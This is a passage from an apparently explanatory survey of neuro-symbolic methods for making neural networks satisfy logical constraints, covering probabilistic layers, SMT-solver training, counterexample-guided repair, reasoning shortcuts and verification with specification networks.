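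PAL's integrals can require much more computation as the number of output variables grows. A polynomial of degree 12 can have 91 terms in two variables but 646,646 in ten, and the number of simplices can also grow quickly. PAL's prediction experiments all had two output variables. The precomputed integrals also apply to only one region, so a constraint that changes from one input to the next would require new integrals.

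### Predicting where people will walk

The first prediction experiment used artificial data inside a star-shaped region. Kurscheidt and colleagues compared PAL with a network that predicts a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions without the star constraint built in. They measured the average log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the density a model gives to the true outcomes. Higher is better. On a 19-pointed star, PAL scored −4.49 and the best mixture −4.65, so PAL's density at the true outcomes was typically about 17 per cent higher. On a three-pointed star, the difference was 0.05, and a simpler version of PAL did slightly worse than the mixtures.

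The second experiment used the Stanford Drone Dataset, aerial videos of pedestrians, cyclists and cars on a university campus. The researchers marked buildings and other obstacles by hand in two scenes. Each network received five positions from a trajectory and predicted where else the person or vehicle might be. DeepSeaProbLog, the third method in the table, is a version of DeepProbLog for real-valued variables. It learns to keep most of its probability inside the allowed region but doesn't guarantee it.

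| Scene | Measure | PAL, 10 knots | PAL, 14 knots | Mixture of 50 | Mixture of 100 | DeepSeaProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log-likelihood | −2.08 | −2.27 | −2.64 | −2.83 | −3.87 |
| 1 | probability inside obstacles | 0% | 0% | 21% | 20% | 49% |
| 2 | log-likelihood | −2.23 | −2.09 | −2.39 | −2.42 | −3.61 |
| 2 | probability inside obstacles | 0% | 0% | 15% | 14% | 36% |

On some trajectories, the mixtures put up to 70 per cent of their probability inside obstacles, but they were given no information about the obstacles. One could simply discard their invalid predictions and rescale the rest, which would raise the log-likelihood of the 50-part mixture by at least about 0.24 in scene 1 and 0.16 in scene 2. PAL would probably still be ahead in scene 1, but in scene 2 the mixture would roughly match PAL's 10-knot version. PAL's advantage in accuracy may therefore be smaller than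 it appears in the table.

The guarantee also covers only single positions. A straight line between two allowed positions can pass through a building, and ruling that out would require a formula over both positions, with at least four output variables.

A planner that needs one position instead of a distribution should use the most likely valid position or a random sample, because the average of the valid positions can be invalid. Kurscheidt and colleagues illustrate PAL with a square from −1 to 1 in each direction and a triangular obstacle with corners at (−0.5, −0.5), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). If every valid position is equally likely, the average is about (0, 0.02), which is inside the obstacle. Finding the most likely valid position is difficult when the region isn't convex. *The Theory and Practice of MAP Inference over Non-Convex Constraints* (Kurscheidt, Masina and colleagues, 2026)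 studies when this can be done exactly and efficiently.

### Rules that are not linear

A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop from a speed of $v$ metres per second. Suppose a rule requires the predicted gap to the next car to be at least this distance. If the speed is an input, the distance is a known number and the rule is a lower limit on the predicted gap. If the network predicts both the speed and the gap, the rule contains the square of an output, which linear arithmetic can't express exactly.

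We can approximate the curve with straight line segments. At 20 and 30 metres per second, the stopping distances are 40 and 90 metres. A line between these two points gives 65 metres at 25 metres per second, where the true distance is 62.5. The line is always on or above the curve, so the approximate rule is safe, but it forbids some acceptable gaps. Halving the width of the segments cuts the largest error to a quarter, from 2.5 to about 0.6 metres. Tangents to the curve would be unsafe because they give distances that are too short.

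Alternating-current power flow is harder. With fixed voltages, no losses and suitable units, the power on a line is $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the difference in phase angle between its ends. Engineers often replace this with $\theta$. At an angle of 0.5 radians, the approximation gives 0.5, but the true flow is about 0.479. For positive angles the approximation overestimates the flow, so it is safe to use for enforcing an upper limit. But a power balance is an equation, so an error in either direction violates it, and outputs that satisfy the approximate equation can leave the real network short of power.

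More pieces reduce this error but create more cases. With eight pieces for each of ten lines, there are over a billion combinations. Many may be impossible, but the solver still has to rule them out, and an exact integrator has to handle every one that remains. If the voltages also vary, the formula multiplies them together, so the approximation has to cover a surface in several dimensions rather than a curve.

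*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) corrects the network's output in several steps. Each step replaces every constraint with a linear approximation near the current output, rather than relying on a fixed one. Suppose a network predicts a speed of 20 and a gap of 30 metres, which is 10 metres too short. One full correction of this kind gives a speed of about 17.65 and a gap of about 30.59 metres, which is still about 0.55 metres too short. A second reduces the shortage to about 2 millimetres.

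The actual method takes smaller, damped steps. Goertzen and colleagues show that it can meet nonlinear constraints within any chosen tolerance, provided the constraints satisfy certain regularity conditions. The output may still violate a constraint by up to that tolerance, but a developer can compensate by adding a small safety margin to the constraint.

### Differential equations and projection

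Many physical laws describe how a quantity changes over time or space. A cooling object, for example, might follow $dT/dt = -k(T - T_{\text{room}})$. One can train a network to predict $T$ at any time, with a penalty for the squared difference between the two sides of the equation at a set of sample times. Unlike PAL, this approach can handle nonlinear rules and derivatives. But the penalty is a soft constraint, like the semantic loss. The network may violate the equation between the sample times, and training rarely reduces the penalty to exactly zero. Kurscheidt and colleagues argue that even a 0.001 per cent chance of breaking a constraint can be harmful in applications such as autonomous driving.

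Projection enforces a hard constraint without using probabilities, by replacing an invalid output with the nearest valid one. If a network predicts 0.9 and 0.8 for the two generators and their combined limit is 1.5, the nearest valid outputs by straight-line distance are 0.8 and 0.7. Finding the nearest valid output is usually much easier than computing an integral, especially with many outputs.

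However, projection moves every invalid prediction to the edge of the allowed region. In the example without maintenance, an eighth of the uniform distribution would end up exactly on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$. PAL would instead spread that probability over the whole allowed region. Rounding errors may also push an output on the edge just outside the region.

When a rule contains an "or", the allowed region can have separate parts, and a small change in the network's output can make the projection jump from one part to another. This makes it harder to train through the projection with gradient descent. Pal and Li address this by turning the projection into a linear program. Suppose the rule is "$x \leq 1$ or $x \geq 3$" and the network outputs 1.9. The nearest allowed points in the two parts are 1, at a distance of 0.9, and 3, at a distance of 1.1. The linear program works with pairs of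 a position and its distance, and allows blends of pairs from the two parts. An equal blend of these two pairs gives the forbidden position 2 with a distance of 1.0, which is larger than 0.9, so the solver returns position 1.

The guarantee requires the solver to return a corner of the program's feasible region. If the network outputs 2, both allowed points are 1 away, and every weighted average of them has the same distance. A solver could then return a point between the corners and break the rule.

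The exact method also has to consider every combination of options from the active rules, so ten rules with two options each produce 1,024 combinations. Pal and Li describe a version that treats each rule separately. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of rules, but the outputs may break some of them. The rules can depend on the input, so a limit that applies only during scheduled maintenance adds no combinations at other times.

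## Using an SMT solver during training

A semantic loss needs a rule that compiles into a circuit, and it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the training set. An SMT solver accepts a wider range of rules and can check a rule for every possible input. But calling a solver during training is slow, and its answers have no useful gradient because they jump from one solution to another.

### A solver as the last layer

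*Grounding Neural Inference with Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) puts the solver inside the network as a layer called SMTLayer, which has no adjustable weights. The layers before it turn a picture into true/false symbols, and the solver computes the answer from those symbols and a formula.

One task is to add two handwritten digits. The network outputs each digit as a five-bit binary number, and the formula is $a + b = y$. The training labels contain only the sums. Suppose the picture shows 3 and 5, but the network classifies them as 3 and 4. SMTLayer rounds the network's ten outputs to true or false and puts them into the formula, and the solver returns 7.

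Changing an output slightly doesn't change this answer, so the true gradient is zero. SMTLayer instead infers from the label that the answer should have been 8, and uses the solver to find which bits are incompatible with that. The solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that contradict each other. Here the core is the last bit of each digit, because the network read 00011 and 00100, and an odd number plus an even number can't equal 8.

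SMTLayer then sends back a gradient that pushes both of these bits towards their opposites, and a gradient of zero for the other eight. The push on the second digit is right, because 5 ends in 1 in binary, but the push on the first would wrongly turn the 3 into a 2, so other training examples have to correct it. When the answer is right, the layer makes the network more confident in all its bits.

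*Learning Modulo Theories* (Fredrikson, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, describes an alternative based on weighted MaxSMT. A weighted MaxSMT solver satisfies every hard constraint and maximizes the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. The formula and the correct sum are hard constraints. Each bit the network predicted is a soft constraint, weighted by the network's confidence in it. If the network is about equally confident in all ten bits, the best solution changes only the last bit of the second digit, which gives 3 and 5.

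Wang and colleagues prove that training with the MaxSMT version converges to the best solution under certain conditions. One is that only one set of symbols fits each correct answer. Digit addition doesn't meet this condition because nine pairs of digits add up to 8. Another is a convexity condition that neural networks generally fail. MaxSMT brought no advantage in the experiments, so all the main results come from training with unsatisfiable cores.

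### What the solver layer learned

The researchers compared SMTLayer with two other systems. SATNet has to learn the rules from examples, while Scallop receives them as a logic program and uses weighted model counting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test set.

| Task | Training data | SMTLayer | SATNet | Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | only pairs of equal digits | 98.1 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
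| Digit sums | half of all possible pairs | 98.6 | 54.8 | 98.4 |
| Digit sums | all possible pairs | 98.5 | 96.7 | 98.6 |
| Equations, first network | equal digits, odd solutions | 98.2 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Equations, second network | equal digits, odd solutions | 25.4 | 18.6 | 21.3 |
| Who is lying? | sentences by three speakers | 86.1 | 84.6 | not possible |
| Sudoku from pictures | 10% of the puzzles | 66.0 | 0.0 | not possible |
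| Sudoku from pictures | all the puzzles | 79.1 | 63.2 | not possible |

For digit sums, SMTLayer could learn from less varied data, though every training set had 60,000 examples. For Sudoku, it solved slightly more puzzles after training on a tenth of the data than SATNet did after training on all of it.

The first row also tests distribution shift, since the network trained only on pairs such as 3 and 3 but had to add pairs such as 3 and 5. It succeeded because it had learned to read digits, and the formula did the addition. When Wang and colleagues examined the symbols, they found that SMTLayer's network had read about 99 per cent correctly and Scallop's about half.

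This fails with the second network for equations. The task was to solve $ax + b = c$ from a picture, and in the training pictures $a$ and $b$ were always equal and $x$ was always odd. This network received the whole picture instead of separate symbols, and it learned these patterns in the training pictures instead of how to read the symbols. The solver can't correct this because it only receives the symbols.

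Sudoku is sensitive to misread symbols too. A network that reads 99.4 per cent of digits correctly will read every digit correctly in only about 80 per cent of puzzles with 36 digits. A misread digit can leave the puzzle without a solution. The layer can then either return a blank or use MaxSMT to override the digits the network is least sure of. Wang and colleagues say in their text that the tests used one of these methods, but in the caption of their results table they say the tests used the other.

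SMTLayer calls the solver on every example, and Z3 runs on a CPU. One pass through the full Sudoku training set took 20 minutes, compared with a minute and a half for SATNet. But SMTLayer needed fewer passes. Its 20 passes through a tenth of the data took about 45 minutes, while SATNet's 100 passes through all of it took about 2.4 hours.

The trained network still needs the solver. In the researchers' comparison on Sudoku puzzles given as text, a method related to the semantic loss used the rules only during training and solved 28 per cent of the puzzles. Z3 solved all of them, in 0.05 seconds each.

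### A last layer that obeys the rule for every input

Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, use the solver to choose weights, so the finished network runs without one. One of their experiments predicts whether someone should get a loan. The rule is that anyone with a salary below $5,000 and no credit history must be refused:

$$\forall x \in X : \; (x_{\text{salary}} < 5000 \,\land\, x_{\text{history}} = 0) \;\Rightarrow\; \hat y_{\text{refuse}} > \hat y_{\text{grant}}.$$

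$X$ contains every combination of feature values within the ranges found in the training data.

Finding weights for a whole network that satisfy such a formula is far beyond current solvers. DeepSaDe therefore trains all layers but the last by gradient descent and uses the solver only for the last one, which is linear. The method works in three steps:

1. Starting from the ranges of the inputs, it uses interval arithmetic to compute a range for every unit in the last hidden layer. These ranges form a box that contains everything the last layer could ever receive.
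2. It copies the features that the rule mentions, here salary and credit history, directly to the last layer.
3. It looks for last-layer weights that satisfy the rule at every point of the box. Since any real input leads to a point in the box, the rule then holds for every input in $X$.

The box also contains points that no input produces, which can make the rule stricter than necessary. The accept-or-reject network, for example, never accepts an input whose $x_1$ is at most 0.5. Its hidden units each range from 0 to 1, so the box contains the point $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, where $y = 1.5$. No input with $x_1 \leq 0.5$ leads there, but DeepSaDe would still reject these weights. It could choose

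$$y = h_1 + h_2 + 6x_1 - 5$$

instead, which is at most $1 + 1 + 3 - 5 = 0$ whenever $x_1 \leq 0.5$. Where both units are active, this network accepts exactly the same inputs as before. But it rejects $(0.6, 0)$, which the original accepts.

For each batch of training examples, DeepSaDe first tries a few steps along the gradient and keeps the longest one that satisfies the rule. If none does, it uses a MaxSMT solver to search a small region around the current weights. The rule is a hard constraint, while the soft constraints are that the network classifies each example in the batch correctly, with several margins.

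Gradient descent then updates the earlier layers, which changes the box, so the rule may no longer hold. DeepSaDe therefore evaluates and saves each network before that update.

Goyal and colleagues compared DeepSaDe with training that penalizes breaking the rule and with training without the rule. DeepSaDe's predictions always obeyed the rule. In the digit and sushi tasks, an answer counts as correct only if every part of it is correct.

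| Task | Compared with | Comparison obeys the rule | Correct: DeepSaDe | Correct: comparison | Time: DeepSaDe | Time: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | semantic loss | 100% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 7 min | 45 s |
| Music genres | semantic loss | 99.97% | 80.1% | 82.5% | 1.8 h | 1.7 min |
| Four digits with a sum above 10 | no rule | 88.0% | 6.6% | 23.9% | 63 h | 54 min |
| Sushi rankings | semantic loss | 100% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 4.9 h | 5 min |

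The music task, whose rule was that any song by the Beatles must be classified as rock or pop, shows what the guarantee adds. The network trained with the semantic loss broke the rule on only 0.03 per cent of the songs. But for 42 per cent of the songs, the verifier Marabou found a counterexample nearby, with no feature changed by more than a tenth of its range. Marabou found no such counterexamples for the network trained with DeepSaDe.

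On a fifth task, predicting household expenses, DeepSaDe's squared error was about a quarter higher than that of a network trained with a penalty (38.4 against 30.5), and training took 28 hours instead of four minutes. The task was hard because 85 per cent of the records violated the constraints the network had to satisfy.

The sushi result is less impressive than it looks in the table. Goyal and colleagues gave the semantic loss a weight high enough to remove all violations, which reduced its accuracy. In the earlier sushi experiments, the semantic loss got more rankings right than DeepSaDe did here, though with some violations. The Semantic Probabilistic Layer got nearly twice as many right with no violations. The experiments used different networks, but a layer that enforces the rule seems the better choice when the rule concerns only the outputs. DeepSaDe is more useful for rules that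 connect outputs to input features, such as the loan rule.

The method's guarantee also holds only within the training ranges. The features in the rule must be inputs of the network, so the method can't enforce "stop if there is a pedestrian in the picture" on a network that receives only pixels.

### Training that is meant to stay fair

*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) aims to guarantee individual fairness, meaning that changing only a protected attribute never changes the prediction. It starts from a network that a solver has proved fair and tries to keep it fair through every training update.

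Each starting network has random weights very close to zero. Fairify, the tool that had proved none of 25 trained networks fair, proved all six starting networks fair in 2 to 38 minutes each. The proofs were probably easy because a network with such small weights gives nearly everyone the same answer. On the census data, the starting network's accuracy was 75.4 per cent, about the same as predicting a low income for everybody.

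During training, Zhang and Sun use randomised response, which sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with a different value chosen at random. They set the probability of replacement so that, on average, the updates that would make the network depend on the attribute cancel out.

But an average of zero doesn't guarantee fairness. Suppose a network accepts people whose score $x + bs$ is above 0, where $s$ is 1 for men and $-1$ for women. It is fair if $b = 0$. If we assign $s$ at random, each example in a batch pushes $b$ up or down with equal probability. Even if all the pushes are equally strong, they cancel exactly in only about one in ten batches of 64. If $b$ becomes 0.001, someone with $x = 0.0005$ is accepted as a man but rejected as a woman. Larger samples bring $b$ closer to zero, but hardly ever to exactly zero.

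The proofs reflect this gap, since they assume steps small enough for a linear approximation and a variance that shrinks to zero. The main theorem concludes only that the network "is expected to be individually fair" after one update. A later proposition claims a guarantee for the whole of training, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The argument about updates also starts from two people having exactly equal scores, while Fairify proves only that they get the same class.

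In nine tests on six datasets, Zhang and Sun changed the protected attribute of everyone in the test data, and no prediction changed. With ordinary training on the law school data, changing gender altered about 74 per cent of the predictions. Average accuracy fell only from 80.8 to 80.2 per cent, and training on the census data took 2 per cent longer. However, they ran the verifier only on the starting networks, so there is no proof for the trained ones.

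They also left out the simplest comparison, a network that never receives the protected attribute and so is individually fair without any proof.

### Verify, retrain and verify again

The oldest way to combine a solver with training is to alternate between them. A verifier looks for a counterexample, the developer adds it to the training data and retrains, and the verifier checks the new network. If the verifier proves the property, the final network is guaranteed to satisfy it, however it was trained.

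Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, automate this loop. They add a penalty for each counterexample $x_i$ to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta) + \sum_i \mu_i \max(0, -s_\theta(x_i)).$$

Here $s_\theta(x_i)$ is negative if the network breaks the property at $x_i$, and $\mu_i$ is a weight that the program adjusts during retraining. The ordinary loss is meant to preserve the network's accuracy. To save time, SpecRepair searches for counterexamples with a fast optimiser and calls the verifier only when the optimiser finds none. It stops if the repair has not succeeded after a fixed number of rounds.

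The limit is necessary because the loop might never end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives an example with one adjustable number, $\theta$. The network computes $\theta - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and its output must never be negative, so $\theta$ has to be at least 1. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0 and each repair raises it just enough to fix the latest counterexample. If the verifier returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, getting closer to 1/2 but never reaching it, $\theta$ stays below 1/2 forever.

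A verifier that always returned the worst violation would return $x = 1$ first, and one repair would be enough. Boetius and colleagues prove that with such a verifier the loop always ends for linear models and single ReLUs, if the property is linear and the inputs are bounded. The loop can run forever on networks with unbounded inputs. They couldn't determine whether it always ends for ordinary networks with bounded inputs, the usual case.

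In experiments on networks for aircraft collision avoidance and handwritten digits, looking for the worst violation often reduced the number of rounds, but stopping at the first counterexample was faster overall in most cases.

A repair can also stop without succeeding. In one test on linear models with a single input, a method that finds a repair whenever one exists left 72 per cent of the models meeting the specification, including those that already met it. With SpecRepair, only 58 per cent met it.

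A repair can also introduce a new fault. At radius 0.2 around $(0.9, 0.5)$, the accept-or-reject network has the counterexample $(0.7, 0.5)$, where $y = -0.1$. Raising the output bias from $-0.5$ to $-0.3$ fixes this point and makes the network robust at that radius. But the network now accepts $(0.5, 0)$, which breaks the rule that it must reject every input with $x_1 \leq 0.5$. A developer who verified only robustness would miss this fault. No choice of output weights and bias satisfies both requirements, so retraining would have to change the hidden units too.

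*SoundnessBench* (2024) describes a similar problem. Training a network on newly generated input changes often made it fail on earlier ones. Those networks were deliberately trained to contain hidden counterexamples, which made training harder than usual. Keeping every old counterexample in the training data helps, but the network can still fail at points between them. *PRUNE* (2025) notes that retraining may not remove an error and may introduce new ones.

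Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, used such a loop for a network that steers a spacecraft. They trained a second network to assign each state a number that falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the spacecraft reaches its goal. Unsafe states must have higher numbers than any state the spacecraft can reach. If a verifier proves both conditions, the spacecraft will reach its goal without entering an unsafe state. When the verifier found a counterexample, they retrained on points sampled around it so that the network wouldn't just memorise a single point.

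Certified training uses whole regions instead of individual points. The loss includes a bound that the verifier computes for a region, and training adjusts the network until this bound is enough to prove the property. In the example above, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of $-0.5$ for $y$ in the original network, and the goal of training would be to raise it above 0. The true minimum is $-0.1$, so this may change the network more than necessary. But *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that for a quadrotor drone, verification was five times as fast after certified training as after training on counterexamples.

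The table compares these methods with the semantic loss and the enforcing layers.

| Method | Rules it accepts | Guarantee | Cost in training | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | true/false outputs | none | compile once, then one circuit pass per example | none |
| Enforcing layer | true/false outputs, or linear limits on a few numbers | every output obeys the rule | a circuit pass or precomputed integrals per example | the layer runs on every input |
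| SMTLayer | anything the solver can handle, with true/false symbols going in and out | an answer fits the symbols used, which may be misread | solver calls for every example | a solver call for every input |
| DeepSaDe | formulas linking input features to outputs | holds for every input within the training ranges | 10 to 500 times the usual time | none |
| Fairness training | individual fairness only | claimed for every input, but argued only for the average update | about 2% more, plus one verification at the start | none |
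| Counterexample-guided retraining | anything the verifier can handle | complete if the last verification succeeds | repeated retraining and verification, possibly without end | none |

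## What satisfying a constraint does not guarantee

A network can satisfy a rule about red lights on every input and still drive a car through a red light, because it fails to recognise the light or because the developer wrote the wrong rule. A network that satisfies a rule on its training images may also violate it on other images.

### Obeying a rule by missing the red light

Suppose a driving network gives a probability of 0.9 to "the light is red" and 0.3 to "go", and we treat the two as independent. The rule is that they must not both be true. It holds with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.73$, and the derivatives of the semantic loss are

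$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_{\text{red}}} = \frac{0.3}{0.73} \approx 0.41, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_{\text{go}}} = \frac{0.9}{0.73} \approx 1.23.$$

Both derivatives are positive, so gradient descent lowers both outputs. With a step size of 0.1, "red" drops to about 0.86 and "go" to about 0.18, and the rule then holds with probability 0.85. Part of this improvement comes from making the network less sure that the light is red, which is harmful if the light is red.

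The derivative of the loss with respect to each output is proportional to the other output, so the lower output has the larger derivative. If the network had given 0.6 to "red" and 0.9 to "go", the derivatives would be 1.96 and 1.30, and training would mainly lower the probability of a red light.

Labelling the light as red helps, because the ordinary loss then adds $-1.11$ to the derivative for "red" in the first case, which outweighs the 0.41. In the second case it adds $-1.67$, which does not outweigh the semantic loss's derivative, so "red" would still fall at first if both losses had the same weight. The developer can give the semantic loss a smaller weight, or hold "red" fixed when computing that loss's gradient so that it changes only "go".

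### Right decisions from wrong concepts

Developers often label only the final decision, so the network has to learn concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian" without labels for them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights makes the right decision on every picture. But if a developer reuses its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians in an emergency.

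In a reasoning shortcut, a network fits the training labels as well as any network could, but its concepts don't match the true ones. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the network already predicts their labels correctly.

To count the possible shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues assume that each picture has definite true concepts $g$, which determine the correct label $\beta(g)$. A map $\alpha$ describes how a network reads the concepts, so $\alpha(g)$ is its reading when the truth is $g$. Training on labels can't rule out a map that always leads to the correct label:

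$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

The number of shortcuts is the number of maps that meet this condition, minus one for the correct map.

The earlier task was to decide whether two digits, each 0 or 1, differ. There are four pairs of digits, so there are $4^4 = 256$ maps from the true pair to the pair read. For each true pair, two readings give the right label, so $2^4 = 16$ maps meet the condition, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the same network reads each digit separately, only two maps meet the condition, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1. This fits the experiment by van Krieken and colleagues, in which 11 of 20 networks swapped the digits.

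The same count shows how much each remedy can help. Each row after the first adds one requirement to correct labels.

| Requirement | Maps left if one network reads the whole picture | Maps left if it reads each digit separately |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 16 | 2 |
| Both digits correct for one labelled pair | 8 | 1 |
| Correct answers to "are both digits 1?" | 4 | 1 |
| Different readings for different pairs | 4 | 2 |

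The last row corresponds to reconstruction, which trains the network to rebuild the picture from its concepts. This stops the network from giving different pairs the same reading, but it can rebuild a picture just as well from swapped digits. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), a study of these remedies, tested reconstruction on the XOR of three bits. By the formula above, reconstruction cuts the number of maps from 65,536 to 576 if one network reads all three bits together. In the study, DeepProbLog learned a shortcut both with and without reconstruction.

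Extra tasks help if they depend on the concepts differently. In the driving example, with only the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light", 27 maps always lead to the right decision. If we also train on the ambulance's decisions in emergencies, 4 maps remain. The three shortcuts among them can only get the light wrong when there is a pedestrian, and that mistake changes neither vehicle's decision. However, someone has to find a suitable second task and label examples of it.

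Labelling concepts addresses the problem most directly but takes the most work. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tries to reduce this work with prototypes. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers and assigns it the concept with the nearest prototype. If pictures of different concepts form separate clusters, the number of possible shortcuts depends on which concepts have at least one labelled example.

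Ensembles can make a network less confident in shortcuts, but they don't remove the shortcuts. Averaging the predictions of a network that reads the digits correctly with those of one that swaps them gives each reading a probability of 0.5. In the dashboard-camera test by van Krieken and colleagues, the BEARS ensemble was the best calibrated method but still identified the concepts poorly.

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review the research since then and report shortcuts in many kinds of task and system. They conclude that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that doesn't require a lot of labelling.

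### When the formula is wrong

The network may also learn from a rule that doesn't express what the developer meant. Bortolotti and colleagues measured how often language models write such rules. They used 18 tasks that already had a correct formula, including Sudoku, sushi rankings and the ROAD-R traffic rules.

Each language model received a description of the rule in ordinary language and a list of the variables with their meanings. It had to write a formula, or a short program that generates one. If the result contained a syntax error, the model received the error message and could try again. The researchers then used model counting to find how many assignments satisfied both the result and the correct formula, only one of them, or neither.

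A formula is too strict if it forbids valid assignments and too loose if it allows invalid ones. The table combines the results of three models with 8 to 117 billion parameters, so each column covers 54 attempts.

| Result | Detailed description | Less detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 37 | 22 |
| Too strict | 1 | 3 |
| Too loose | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong in both ways | 1 | 9 |
| Comparison did not finish | 0 | 2 |
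| No usable result | 13 | 14 |

With detailed descriptions, 37 of the 41 usable formulas were exactly right. This slightly overstates the models' accuracy because it excludes the 13 failures, five of which were also wrong formulas: three were unsatisfiable and two left out variables. The largest model did much better than the other two, producing usable formulas for all 18 tasks and getting 16 exactly right. With less detailed descriptions, it got only nine right.

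The one overly strict formula in the first column is the puzzle rule mentioned earlier, which allowed only 2 per cent of the valid assignments. It made the output layer's predictions less accurate, yet every prediction obeyed the correct rule, because anything that obeys the stricter version also obeys the correct one. A developer who measured only how often the predictions obeyed the rule would have seen a perfect score. With the less detailed description, the two larger models also wrote formulas that allowed only 2 per cent, and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.45 and 0.54.

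A small mistake can make a rule this strict. Writing "and" instead of "or" in the cat-and-dog rule leaves only one of its three valid assignments. Making the same mistake in four such rules with separate variables leaves only one of their 81 combined valid assignments.

After training with the overly strict puzzle formula as a semantic loss, only 42 per cent of the network's predictions obeyed the correct formula, compared with 66 per cent after training without any rule. The strict formula ruled out most of the labels in the training data, so the semantic loss and the loss on the labels pushed the network in opposite directions.

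Formulas that are wrong in both ways can do even more harm. For the traffic rules, the formula that the smallest model generated from the less detailed description allowed almost eight times as many sets of labels as the correct rules. The output layer enforced this formula on every prediction, and all of the predictions broke the correct rules.

A developer usually has no correct formula to compare with, but can check the rule against labelled examples. This check would have exposed the error in the puzzle formula immediately. It can't show that a rule is too loose, because the labelled examples are all valid. To find out whether a rule is too loose, the developer can use a solver to find assignments that the rule allows and show them to someone who knows the subject. People who know the subject also make mistakes, and the fairness formula that Biswas and Rajan printed contains one.

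The study probably makes the task look easier than it is, because the researchers chose the variables for the models. But they tested only open-weight models, so the strongest systems of 2026 may make fewer errors.

### Checking a rule after training

A network trained with a correct rule may still break it. In the same study, a semantic loss with the correct formula raised the share of test predictions that obeyed the rule from 6 to 88 per cent for sushi rankings and from 65 to 81 per cent for traffic labels. For Sudoku, the share rose only from 11 to 23 per cent.

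The loss is also an average, so it can be low despite a serious violation. The average semantic loss over 10,000 pictures can be as low as 0.001 even if the network gives the rule a probability of only 0.00005 on one of them. Neither the loss nor a test set covers the inputs between the examples.

To check the rule on every input in a region, we write the trained network as a formula and add the negation of the rule. Suppose the accept-or-reject network's output $y$ is now the score for "go", and a second output $r = 0.6 - x_1$ is the score for "red". Each counts as true if its score is above 0. This is the same as a sigmoid probability above 0.5, so the formula doesn't need to include the sigmoid. The solver receives the network's constraints along with

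$$y > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad r > 0.$$

If every training example has an $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.9, the network obeys the rule on all of them. Any such input with $x_1$ below 0.6 gives a negative $y$. But over the whole square, the solver can return the counterexample $(0.58, 0.02)$, where $y = 0.06$ and $r = 0.02$. Such counterexamples make up 1 per cent of the square. If we restrict the query to $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.9, the solver returns UNSAT, which proves that the network obeys the rule in that region.

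We might want to prove something stronger, for example that the rule holds with a probability of at least 0.99 on every input. This condition multiplies two sigmoids, which linear arithmetic can't express. But it holds whenever either probability is at most 0.01, which means a score of at most about $-4.6$. The solver can therefore search for an input where both scores are above $-4.6$. UNSAT proves the claim, but an input that the solver finds may still meet the 0.99 threshold. For example, if both probabilities are 0.05, the rule holds with probability 0.9975.

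The difference between satisfying a constraint on test examples and satisfying it across a whole region can be large in practice, as it was in the music experiment by Goyal and colleagues. A developer can retrain on the counterexamples or, if the constraint concerns only the outputs, add a layer that enforces it.

Neither a proof that a network satisfies the constraint nor a layer that enforces it shows that the network recognises red lights, because a network that never outputs "red" satisfies the constraint on every input.

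### Defining a stop sign with another network

To prove that a car brakes for stop signs, we need a formula that picks out the pictures containing one. Writing such a formula in terms of pixels would mean describing every possible position, shape, angle and colour of a sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network as the definition instead, which they call a specification network. If $f$ is the driving network and $g$ detects stop signs, the property is

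$$\forall x : \; g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

The solver receives both networks in one formula, with the same picture as input, and searches for a picture where $g$ detects a stop sign and $f$ doesn't decelerate. UNSAT means that $f$ decelerates for every picture in which $g$ detects a stop sign. The paper's theorem mistakenly states that the property holds if the negated formula is satisfiable.

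Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to handle such queries and tested it on small networks for handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The traffic-sign pictures had only 16 by 16 pixels, and no network had more than 105 hidden units. The 2,200 queries covered three kinds of property:

- If the specification network detects a certain digit or sign, the main network gives the same answer.
- If a picture resembles the training data, the main network is confident in its answer.
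- Two networks with the same task give nearly the same outputs.

The solver proved the first property for traffic signs in all 50 queries. It found counterexamples to everything else, except for one digit benchmark that exceeded the half-hour limit.

The 50 proofs are surprisingly strong, because they cover every possible picture of that size, including random noise. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains them. Another possibility is that some specification networks never output "yes", which would make the property true without testing anything. Xie and colleagues don't report checking for this, although one query per specification network would be enough to check.

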